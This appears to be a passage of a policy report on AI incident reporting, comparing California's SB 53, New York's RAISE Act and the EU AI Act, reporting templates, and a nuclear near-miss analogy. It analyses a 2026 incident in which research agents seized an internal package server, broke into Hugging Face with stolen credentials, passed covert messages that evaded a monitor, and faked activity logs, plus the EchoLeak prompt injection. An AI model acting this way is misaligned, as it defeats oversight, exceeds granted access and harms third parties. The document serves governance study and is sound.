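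The duty on general-purpose models already applies, but the Act leaves its details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may choose to sign. The Code's deadlines start when a signatory learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for critical infrastructure.

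*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on their public arrangements as of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How the American threshold rose

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws would have required reports on more events. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. Legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to events "that actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Two industry groups, the Silicon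 Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

So the injury requirement was a deliberate concession. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. A theft of model weights that damages property counts under the whistleblower protections, but a theft counts under the reporting rules only if it causes death or bodily injury.

New York's original RAISE Act would have required companies to report "safety incidents". According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, these included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Examples included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, unauthorized access to its weights, and a critical failure of controls. The harm threshold was about as extreme as California's, but companies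 would have had to report signs of the danger even if no harm had occurred. The 2026 rewrite replaced this trigger with California's.

### Testing the July 2026 incident against SB 53

SB 53 applies only to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Assume that OpenAI's models passed that line.

In July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, the theft would not have been reportable under the weights category, because nobody was injured.

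The catastrophe category comes closer to covering the incident. Agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three behaviors on the statute's list. But the known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, and a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage hasn't materialized until something of that size happens. A lawyer might argue that a smaller harm is enough because the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" doesn't repeat the figures, but that argument is weak.

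The incident falls outside SB 53's loss-of-control category, as it does the weights category, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. From July 8 to 19, agents worked on systems they had no permission to use, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know. That is a loss of control in any ordinary sense, though SB 53 never defines the term.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. People could reasonably disagree about each of its three conditions.

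The threshold requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Breaking out through a software flaw isn't deception by itself, but Mission Local reports that the outside investigators found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which clearly subverts monitoring. Agents also tried to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so part of the deception was aimed at a control that didn't exist.

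The behavior must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on assigned software, not deception of OpenAI, so on a literal reading the exemption does not apply. Mission Local's article summarizes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". If officials also read the law that way, the exemption would cover much of what frontier developers do with a model before release.

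Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute provides no way to measure the increase. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, which is some evidence that it revealed a larger danger. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 casualties. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides that the risk did not increase, the state may never learn of the incident.

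Snow's conclusion therefore follows easily for three of the four categories but is open to challenge on deception. The best public evidence of deception, OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation, appeared 16 days after he spoke. The Office of Emergency Services did not soften its position afterward, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all the security breaches involving AI companies. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, now says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold.

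Anthropic's break-ins fall outside SB 53 more clearly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, so there was little deception to report. Mission Local lists another incident the law did not cover, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters made it public in September.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the July 2026 incident, so the state can pursue a case without receiving a report. But he has to learn about an incident before he can investigate it, and he learned about this one because OpenAI and Hugging Face made it public.

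### The same facts in Europe and New York

Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have applied, because an internal hacking test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and the reporting duty doesn't start until December 2027.

It is harder to say whether Article 55 applies. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant this test to reach the real world. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a regulator could argue that its involvement was enough for Article 55 to apply.

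If the Act did apply, someone would have to show that the incident was serious. It killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Two other arguments are more promising, though neither is certain to succeed. One is that using people's stolen credentials violated their data protection rights, and the other is that breaking into a company's servers and copying private code did serious harm to property.

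The Code of Practice fits the facts better than any of the statutes. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights as examples. The Code doesn't settle whether such a breach must also meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. OpenAI signed the Code, so the cautious course would have been to report by July 25, five days after it traced the intrusion to its own agents.

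New York's law would have led to the same result as California's, because both use the same definition. The RAISE Act was also not yet in force, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which may exclude a model used only in another state. The case for reporting would have been much stronger under the original RAISE Act, because agents had acted in ways no user requested and OpenAI's network controls had failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether these events suggested a danger to 100 people.

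The deadline for reporting matters as much as the trigger. Suppose that the takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI's responders found on July 5, had been reportable by itself. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out. A report by July 8 would have forced someone at OpenAI to write down what had happened while the company was deciding whether to resume. It would not have stopped anything by itself, since neither state's law gives the office receiving the report power to halt a test.

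### Three kinds of trigger

Reporting laws can require a report after harm, dangerous behavior by a model, or a safeguard failure. The table applies each of these triggers to real events and to one hypothetical theft. The harm and deception columns use SB 53's standard.

| Event | Harm | Deception of the developer | Failure of a named safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over Artifactory | No | Arguable | Yes |
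| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorized actions online in a UK government test | No | Unclear | Perhaps not, because the testers had allowed internet access |
| A thief copies a model's weights and injures nobody | No | No | Yes |

Harm is the easiest of the three to verify. A victim, a hospital or the police will often know about it independently, so a company that stays silent risks exposure. But harm triggers produce few reports when the bar is high. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that when SB 53 passed, it was "no secret" that no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If almost nothing qualifies, readers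 won't be able to tell whether the year was safe or the threshold was too high.

Companies can also dispute how to count harm. If an agent causes $600 million of damage at each of two firms, that could be one incident above California's $1 billion threshold or two below it. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem because no standard defines when an AI incident begins and ends or whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. With a much lower threshold, such as any injury that involved an AI system, however incidentally, companies would have to report many events that their widely used chatbots did not cause.

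The main advantage of a reporting trigger based on a model's behavior is that it can apply before anyone is hurt. But it depends on what the model was trying to do, and investigators disagree about that even with full transcripts. Anthropic took until September to revise its July interpretation of its own incidents, and a company facing a 72-hour deadline would have to decide much faster.

Developers can also easily avoid behavior triggers without lying. They can describe more of their tests as evaluations designed to elicit bad behavior, or monitor less, since they can't report deception they never detect. If the law dropped the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, the receiving office could get more reports than it can handle, because METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests alone.

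A safeguard trigger avoids the question of motive. It would require a developer to report when a barrier it relied on did not hold, for example when an agent reached the internet from a test meant to be isolated or took administrator rights over a shared system. This rule would have made OpenAI's case reportable by July 5 at the latest. It would also have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where nobody knew the isolation was missing.

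Requiring developers to report failed safeguards also has problems. A safeguard that isn't in place can't fail, and OpenAI ran its July tests without the protections it applies to products. If developers write the list of safeguards, they have a reason to keep it short and vague. Safeguards also fail constantly in small ways. Sidhu and colleagues warn that growing numbers of automated alerts already burden the people who check them, and a rule that turned each alert into a report would move that burden to the state.

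The most practical answer is probably for law or regulation to list a few safeguards whose failure must be reported. The list would include isolation of tests, protection of weights, monitoring of agents and the ability to shut a model down. Developers would have to report a failure within days if it touched another organization's systems or gave an agent control of a shared internal system. Lesser failures could go into a periodic count. SB 53 already has a channel for that count, since large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

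### The dispute over SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks its threshold is too high. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered the July 2026 incident through "multiple state pathways". He is probably right about that, because SB 1047's trigger included autonomous behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The trigger closely resembled the one in the original RAISE Act.

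Supporters of SB 1047 say its benefits would have gone beyond reporting. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it would have allowed work on mandatory audits to start. It is uncertain whether any of that would have stopped the agents. OpenAI's own staff could see the precursors, and an annual audit might not have coincided with them.

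Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that is true of only part of the law. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what must be reported, isn't on that list, and the Office of Emergency Services has no power to rewrite it, so changing it would take a new statute.

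OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The shift makes a wider law easier to pass. OpenAI gives up relatively little by making it, since the company had already disclosed its most embarrassing incident and a new reporting duty would bind its competitors too. Calling for expanded safeguards also doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular trigger for reporting.

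The Office of Emergency Services reasonably argues that it should not receive a report of every hack involving an AI company. If a criminal steals payroll records from OpenAI, for instance, other laws already apply. But legislators could exclude such cases by requiring reports only of intrusions that an AI model carried out, whether or not anyone was injured.

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the basic design of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, with companies choosing their own safety practices and the state checking their claims. They say California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the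 government, and they count how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape the law for years. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also supports the three states' approach. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against dictating how a company must build its sandbox, but a weaker one for a high reporting threshold, because transparency is supposed to reveal the problems that detailed rules would otherwise have to anticipate. By that standard SB 53 did poorly in its first year, since the most informative incidents so far reached the public through voluntary disclosure and the press.

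### Agents and open models outside the frontier

All three state laws place their duties on companies that train very large models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang (2026) object to this scope, which is a more basic issue than the threshold. They argue that computing power is a poor guide to danger once a model can act as an agent, and they would look at how autonomous the system is, where people use it and which tools it has.

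They consider one event of June 2026 more worrying than the OpenAI incident. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm escaped, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it. A company that publishes a model's weights generally can't see what happens on other people's computers, and these laws don't require the person running the model to report.

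Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend across the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build products on a model and those that deploy them. SB 1047 is a partial precedent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

Wider coverage would bring in many small firms with no safety staff, and some would report badly or not at all. Matias and Zhang accept that incident data will be unreliable without common standards, and that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to make filing cheaper. California already offers a partial route to wider coverage by letting members of the public submit critical safety incidents through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial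 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. The state may review those reports but doesn't have to, and the incidents must still meet the same definition.

A modest first step would be to keep mandatory reporting for frontier developers and give everyone else an easy way to report voluntarily. If someone built a worm on a downloaded model, the first company to find it on its network might then report it, though the worm would already have begun to spread.

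### Bills that would change the trigger

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to cover that summer's loss-of-control cases. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

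Her office's summary identifies the incidents the bill is meant to cover but not the kind of trigger it would use, so much will depend on the statutory wording. If the bill only removed the injury requirement from loss of control, it would probably cover the incident involving OpenAI's agents. Anthropic could still argue that it never lost control of Claude, because it had told the model to attack and had mistakenly left the network open. A trigger based on failed isolation would weaken that argument.

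AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or require a company to disclose information about it. Fast reports would then serve a purpose they lack today, because an official who heard about a takeover like the one on July 5 could order the tests to stop. The bill would define large developers by their spending on frontier research and development, with a threshold of $100 million a year, so a well-funded laboratory without revenue would also face the strongest requirements.

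The one-hour deadline is defensible for a phone call to the police but unrealistic for anything more. On July 19, OpenAI took more than five hours just to begin stopping the runs after its monitoring tool raised an alert.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would broaden the reporting trigger nationwide. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the July 2026 version defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require no harm. The bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, where a bill known as GAAIA had allowed 15 days. The commentary's main reservation is that the government would receive a lot of information but could still act only on large events. Congress has not passed either bill.

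A federal law could also change which incident reports the states receive. California may let a company satisfy SB 53 by following federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own, in which case the company would not have to file separately with the state. New York allows the same substitution but requires companies to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them.

New York may be able to lower its reporting threshold without new legislation. The RAISE Act authorizes the new office in the Department of Financial Services to write regulations and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to collect reports on safeguard failures that don't qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer might sue, arguing that legislators deliberately chose the narrower definition a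 few months earlier.

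## What should a report contain?

People read an incident report to decide what to do next, and a useful one helps them answer five questions:

- What happened? Readers need the dates, the model, what it did, which systems it touched and what it left behind. The last item is easy to overlook. On July 19, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on another of its research models found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access.
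- What could have happened? A near miss leaves little damage to describe, so the report has to name the harm that was becoming possible and the steps that remained before it.
- Which safeguards failed, and which held? An agent that got as far as the last barrier is a more urgent problem than one that still had three barriers ahead of it.
- Why did it happen? The answer covers the decisions of staff as well as the behavior of the model.
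- Who else is at risk? Other companies may run the same software or buy tests from the same supplier, and other teams may be using a model that came out of the same training run.

### How the main templates compare

The OECD designed its template for governments everywhere and for reports from anyone. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects the template's 29 fields from 88 found in four existing systems, including a database of product recalls. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the name of the AI system and the company that developed it are optional. Making them optional suits members of the public, who may not know which model they were dealing with, but a frontier developer does know.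 A regulator that adopts the template should therefore make those fields mandatory for developers, which the OECD allows.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists what a report should contain when the law requires a company to file one. The list is based on a dozen AI databases and documents, and on reporting systems in transportation, health care and cybersecurity. It treats a near miss, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty intersection, as a separate type of event. It divides severity into seven factors, including whether the damage can be repaired, how long it lasted and whether the people affected could have opted out. Companies would also have to attach a model card, which describes a model's intended use, training data and test results.

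Sidhu and colleagues designed the newest of the three templates with incomplete early reports in mind. Reporters mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from what may have caused it, so that a wrong guess about the cause doesn't distort the account of the event.

| Question | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Title and description; date and country optional | Type of event, dates, location, sector | Start, detection and end dates; observed behavior |
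| What could have happened? | "Hazard" or "serious hazard" as a level of severity | "Near miss" as a type of event | No separate field |
| Which safeguards failed or held? | No field | Safeguards and policies in place beforehand | Optional field for known limitations and safeguards |
| Why? | How the AI system relates to the incident; optional fields on training data, the model and interacting systems | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately | Suspected factors, as text and checkboxes |
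| Who else is at risk? | Breadth of deployment, optional | Size of the affected population | Interaction with other systems, optional |

All three templates are weakest on safeguards. Dixon and Frase argue that near misses can reveal the conditions that prevented harm, but their template lists only which safeguards were in place, not which ones worked. None of the templates has a field for other organizations that use the same vulnerable component. That may be the most useful information in a report for frontier developers, because a flaw in one company's package store is probably present in everyone else's copy.

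The templates also fit products better than they fit internal tests. Sidhu and colleagues include a release date, which a research model may never have, and a list of intended uses such as hiring, medical diagnosis and chatbots. A training run or a hacking evaluation would have to go under "other". A developer may also not have written a model card to attach for an experimental model. An extra field for the stage of development (training, evaluation, internal use or public release) would fix much of this.

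The proposals also differ on the reporter's identity, one of the seven design choices that Wei and Heim identified. The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires a first name and surname, while Dixon and Frase allow for anonymity. An employee who reports against the company's wishes would need that option, unlike a company filing its own report.

### Finding out why an agent failed

An engineer can't tell what to fix from a checkbox labeled "model issue". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more detailed framework, which divides the causes of an agent's failure into three types and pairs each with the evidence that would confirm or rule it out. The framework is adapted from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace the chain of causes back from the last mistake.

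| Type of cause | What can go wrong | Evidence specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback; training method; the developer's standing instructions to the model; scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | The standing instructions; scaffolding logs and code; system documentation; records of changes between versions |
| Contextual | An unclear or impossible task; tools that are faulty or too powerful; missing, false or malicious information | The user's request; web pages and files the agent read; each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
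| Cognitive | Errors in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do or carrying it out | No separate source: chain of thought, responses and actions |

System causes are present before anyone gives the agent a task, and they can produce the same failure for many users. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. An investigator would need a record of what changed between versions to test that.

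Contextual causes come from the situation. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history but sometimes can't, because the database limits the number of requests. The agent then gives generic advice instead. Its training may be fine, and the fault would appear only in the record of tool errors.

Cognitive errors are the closest to the incident. A coding agent adding payments to a website could overlook an existing function (observation), fail to recognize that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one (decision-making), or leave out error handling in the code it writes (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behavior, without assuming that an agent has a humanlike mind.

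An incident usually has more than one type of cause. In 2025, security researchers found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending its user an email with hidden instructions, even if the user didn't click on anything. The weakness, called EchoLeak, had a system cause (the scaffolding didn't filter out the instructions) and a contextual one (anybody could put text in the inbox). The cognitive cause is still uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognized the text as suspicious and followed it anyway. These errors need different fixes, and outsiders can't tell which one occurred without the model's chain of thought.

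Chain of thought, actions and basic metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three types of cause. For cognitive errors, they are nearly the only evidence an investigator has. Chain of thought is imperfect evidence because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, and training that penalizes a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Investigators may therefore need to rerun the agent, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This is why Ezell and colleagues want reports to give the exact model version and the settings that control randomness in its output.

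The framework applies to the agent that left the first note on OpenAI's message board on May 12. One contextual cause was that its task depended on a protein database file it couldn't reach. Another was the login that OpenAI had given to many agents at once, which let them write to Artifactory without exploiting any flaw. The cognitive error was in decision-making, since the agent tried an unapproved channel instead of reporting that it was stuck. In its chain of thought, it considered leaving a note to communicate but thought it was unlikely to work. A possible system cause is training that rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. To test that, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model from before and after the training.

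The framework has no category for management. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels, two of which are organizational influences and unsafe supervision. Neither has a clear equivalent among the framework's three types of cause for agents, which are system, contextual and cognitive. An analysis limited to those types could explain everything OpenAI's agents did in late June and still omit the on-call staff's advice that the run need not stop. The checkboxes that Sidhu and colleagues propose do include organizational context and gaps in governance or policy. A report on a frontier model should also record who received each alert, whom they told and what they decided.

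### From first notice to final report

Developers rarely know the cause of an incident by the legal deadline, so Sidhu and colleagues propose a series of linked reports. The receiving body gives the first report a number, which every later report on the same incident also uses. Sidhu and colleagues say the European Commission's template also works in stages, with developers first reporting what went wrong and the likely cause, then giving the definitive root cause in the final report.

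Ezell and colleagues do not divide reports into stages, but they do separate what developers should report from what they should keep in case an investigator needs it. The two proposals fit together well:

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| First notice | Model and version; what the agent did; systems and outside organizations it reached; whether it has stopped; rough extent of the harm; safeguards known to have failed; suspected cause; anyone who needs an urgent warning |
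| Update | Corrected dates and numbers; tools involved and their versions; redacted extracts from logs; other runs or companies with the same weakness; repairs so far |
| Final report | Full sequence of events; each cause and the evidence for it; safeguards that failed and held; decisions by staff; changes made and how the developer tested them; what is still unknown |
| Kept for investigators | Complete logs, including chain of thought; training records; changes between versions; scaffolding code; a copy of the model and its settings; detailed records of tool use |

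Even a date can change between stages. OpenAI places the first message on the board on May 12, but its technical report traces the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory back to April 20. A single start date in a developer's first notice would probably have been wrong, and labeling it "estimated" would have warned readers that it might be.

A single end date is risky because a service can return before the behavior has stopped. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, an incident ends when the system returns to normal functioning. By that definition, OpenAI could have entered July 6, when it brought a rebuilt Artifactory online, but agents were back on the internet two days later. A better form would have one date for when the service returned and another for when the developer confirmed that the behavior had stopped.

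Updates should correct earlier answers without erasing them. In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation of its own break-ins. That interpretation is still useful to other developers because they might make the same mistake with their own logs. If the final report replaced the first, the mistake would disappear from the record.

### Private data, trade secrets and attack details

An agent's logs may hold a customer's private messages, passwords and browsing history. Ezell and colleagues recommend sending redacted extracts with the report and keeping the complete logs. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even from data without names, so the safest course is to include only the extracts that support a specific finding. Internal tests raise the same problem even though they have no customers. In July, the agents' records included the credentials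 of Hugging Face users who had no connection with OpenAI.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the developer decides what counts as one, and the evidence it most wants to protect may be the most informative. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. They marked every paraphrase and stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Regulators could require both practices, so that readers would know where material was missing and whether an outsider thought it mattered.

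Some details would help an attacker. A report can usually name the affected software, its version and the general kind of flaw without including working instructions for exploiting it. The developer can send those instructions privately to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog, and release the public version of the report once a fix is available. But recipients may need the dangerous details quickly. Other companies running the same software can't tell what to check from a notice that mentions only "a flaw in a third-party service".

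Attack details also limit which AI tools recipients can use. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its attack logs with two of Anthropic's models, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An agency that expects to sort reports with AI should arrange access in advance to a model that will read such logs. Developers can put attack commands in a separate attachment so that ordinary tools can still read the main report.

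### How long to keep logs, and how to protect them

Privacy rules and storage costs encourage companies to delete logs early. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that developers extend when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does something riskier, such as making purchases from a user's account.

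Keeping logs for thirty days would not have been enough for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 69 days after the first message on the board, and one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months. The companies could reconstruct these events because they still had the records. Training and evaluation logs usually contain little customer data, so the privacy argument for deleting them is weak. Keeping those logs for at least a year would have covered both cases. Storage costs money, but Anthropic's review covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the largest developers can evidently store records on that scale.

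Investigators also need to know whether the agent could change the record. In July, agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases they saw were small tests that a reader could easily spot. Agents also changed copies of some logs, but Wijk and colleagues did not see them successfully edit the source of the transcripts in the data from July 7 to 13. The agents were rarely trying to deceive people, but the methods they used on the grader could also mislead an investigator.

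Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorized changes, restricting who can open them and recording everyone who does. This isn't quite enough for agents, because a perfectly preserved log can still be false if the agent controlled what went into it. The developer needs a second record from outside the agent's sandbox, such as network traffic, to compare with the transcript. For each log it relies on, a report should state whether the agent could have written to it, what independent record agrees with it and any gaps. Wijk and colleagues, for example, noted that their data had missed a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity.

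### An illustration: a near-miss report for May 2026

The report below is invented. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in late May could have sent one like it to the company's security leaders, and to an outside body if one had accepted reports of near misses. It is written as if the team had spent a day or two checking the agents' transcripts and Artifactory's records, so it treats as unknown anything that only a longer investigation would have found.

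| Field | Entry (illustration, dated May 28, 2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of report | Initial report of a near miss | |
| Dates | Earliest message found: May 12. Staff noticed: about May 26. Still continuing. | Estimated |
| What happened | Agents that should work alone are leaving messages for each other in Artifactory. At least one has used Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. | Known |
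| Model and activity | Research models in training, not intended for release. One task was to find a missing protein database file. This was not a hacking test. | Known |
| Later versions | List every model that continues from these training runs. | Unknown |
| Shared systems | Artifactory, and one login that many research workloads use. | Known |
| Outside systems reached | Not yet checked. Search all outgoing traffic since May 12. | Unknown |
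| Actual harm | None found. | Estimated |
| Possible harm | Agents could pool what they learn, take over Artifactory and attack systems outside OpenAI. | Estimated |
| Safeguards that failed | Separation between agents; the block on internet access. | Known |
| Safeguards that held | No sign that agents have administrator rights. | Estimated |
| Suspected causes | Contextual: impossible tasks and a shared login. Cognitive: agents look for a way around the block instead of stopping. System: training may reward this. | Estimated |
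| Who else is at risk | Every team whose agents use Artifactory, including those running security evaluations. Other companies that run the same software. | Estimated |
| Evidence kept | Transcripts, Artifactory's storage and access records, copies of the models. | Known |
| Action requested | Replace the shared login. Pause the affected runs until someone has removed the message board. Warn the other teams. | |

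The "shared systems" field would have connected this report to every later alert inside OpenAI. When responders traced the network scanning of June 27 to agents using Artifactory, a search for that name would have returned the May report. They already knew that a message board existed, but from the report they would have learned that it was at least six weeks old and that agents had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. The "model and activity" field would have shown that agents started the board while looking for a protein file, so responders could not have attributed the board to the hacking test.

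On July 5, the same field would have shown the message board to the leaders who were deciding how to respond. It would also have identified the shared login, which agents had used on June 26 as the first step in gaining administrator rights. OpenAI removed that login from new research workloads in its July repairs. If it had done so in May, the agents would have had to find another way to gain those rights.

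A "Later versions" field would have linked the report to the evaluations that resumed on July 7. The research model behind most of the July 2026 incident had been trained while the message board was in use. It probably had a different name or version number by July, so a search for the model named in May could have missed it. None of the three templates has a field for later versions, though the change records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep would supply this information.

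A report should also describe what happened in terms of behavior, so that the description still applies if the method changes. In May, agents wrote messages to each other in files. After the repair, they put the messages in folder names, which a monitor looking for the old files would have missed. The description "Agents that should work alone are leaving messages for each other" covers both cases.

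Answering the question about outside systems might have helped most with Hugging Face. A search of outgoing traffic would probably have shown that agents used exposed login tokens there on May 26. Warning Hugging Face then might not have prevented the July intrusion, which has no known link to the May episode. But when Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, OpenAI's staff would have had a written record of their own agents using strangers' credentials on its site, and might have checked those agents before contacting Hugging Face as a customer the next day.

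All of these links depend on someone searching for them. The responders of June 27 were busy with an alert and had no reason to look for a report from another team. Sidhu and colleagues recommend reports that software can read, and an incident system could automatically match each new alert against open reports of this kind. Teams would have to choose the names of shared systems from a common list, because the match fails if one team enters "Artifactory" and another enters "package mirror".

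## How does a near miss become a lesson?

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania 18 months later, according to the introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an account by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day.

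Both crews misread the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level rose even though the reactor was losing water, so the operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Davis-Besse was running at about 9% power, and its crew found the open valve and shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was near full power on March 28, 1979. Its crew took more than two hours to shut its backup valve, and about half the core melted.

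### Where the warning stopped

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. A senior engineer there warned 13 months before the accident that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said the warning "fell between the cracks" and concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

Babcock & Wilcox had other chances to pass the lesson on. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, but it did not tell its customers or stress the failures in its own training. In April 1978, it received a report from an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, who asked how operators would respond to a rising water level and falling pressure. The company took nine months to answer and never told its other customers about the concern.

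A warning that reached Three Mile Island might still have had no effect. Technical analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, without instructions on how to do it. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

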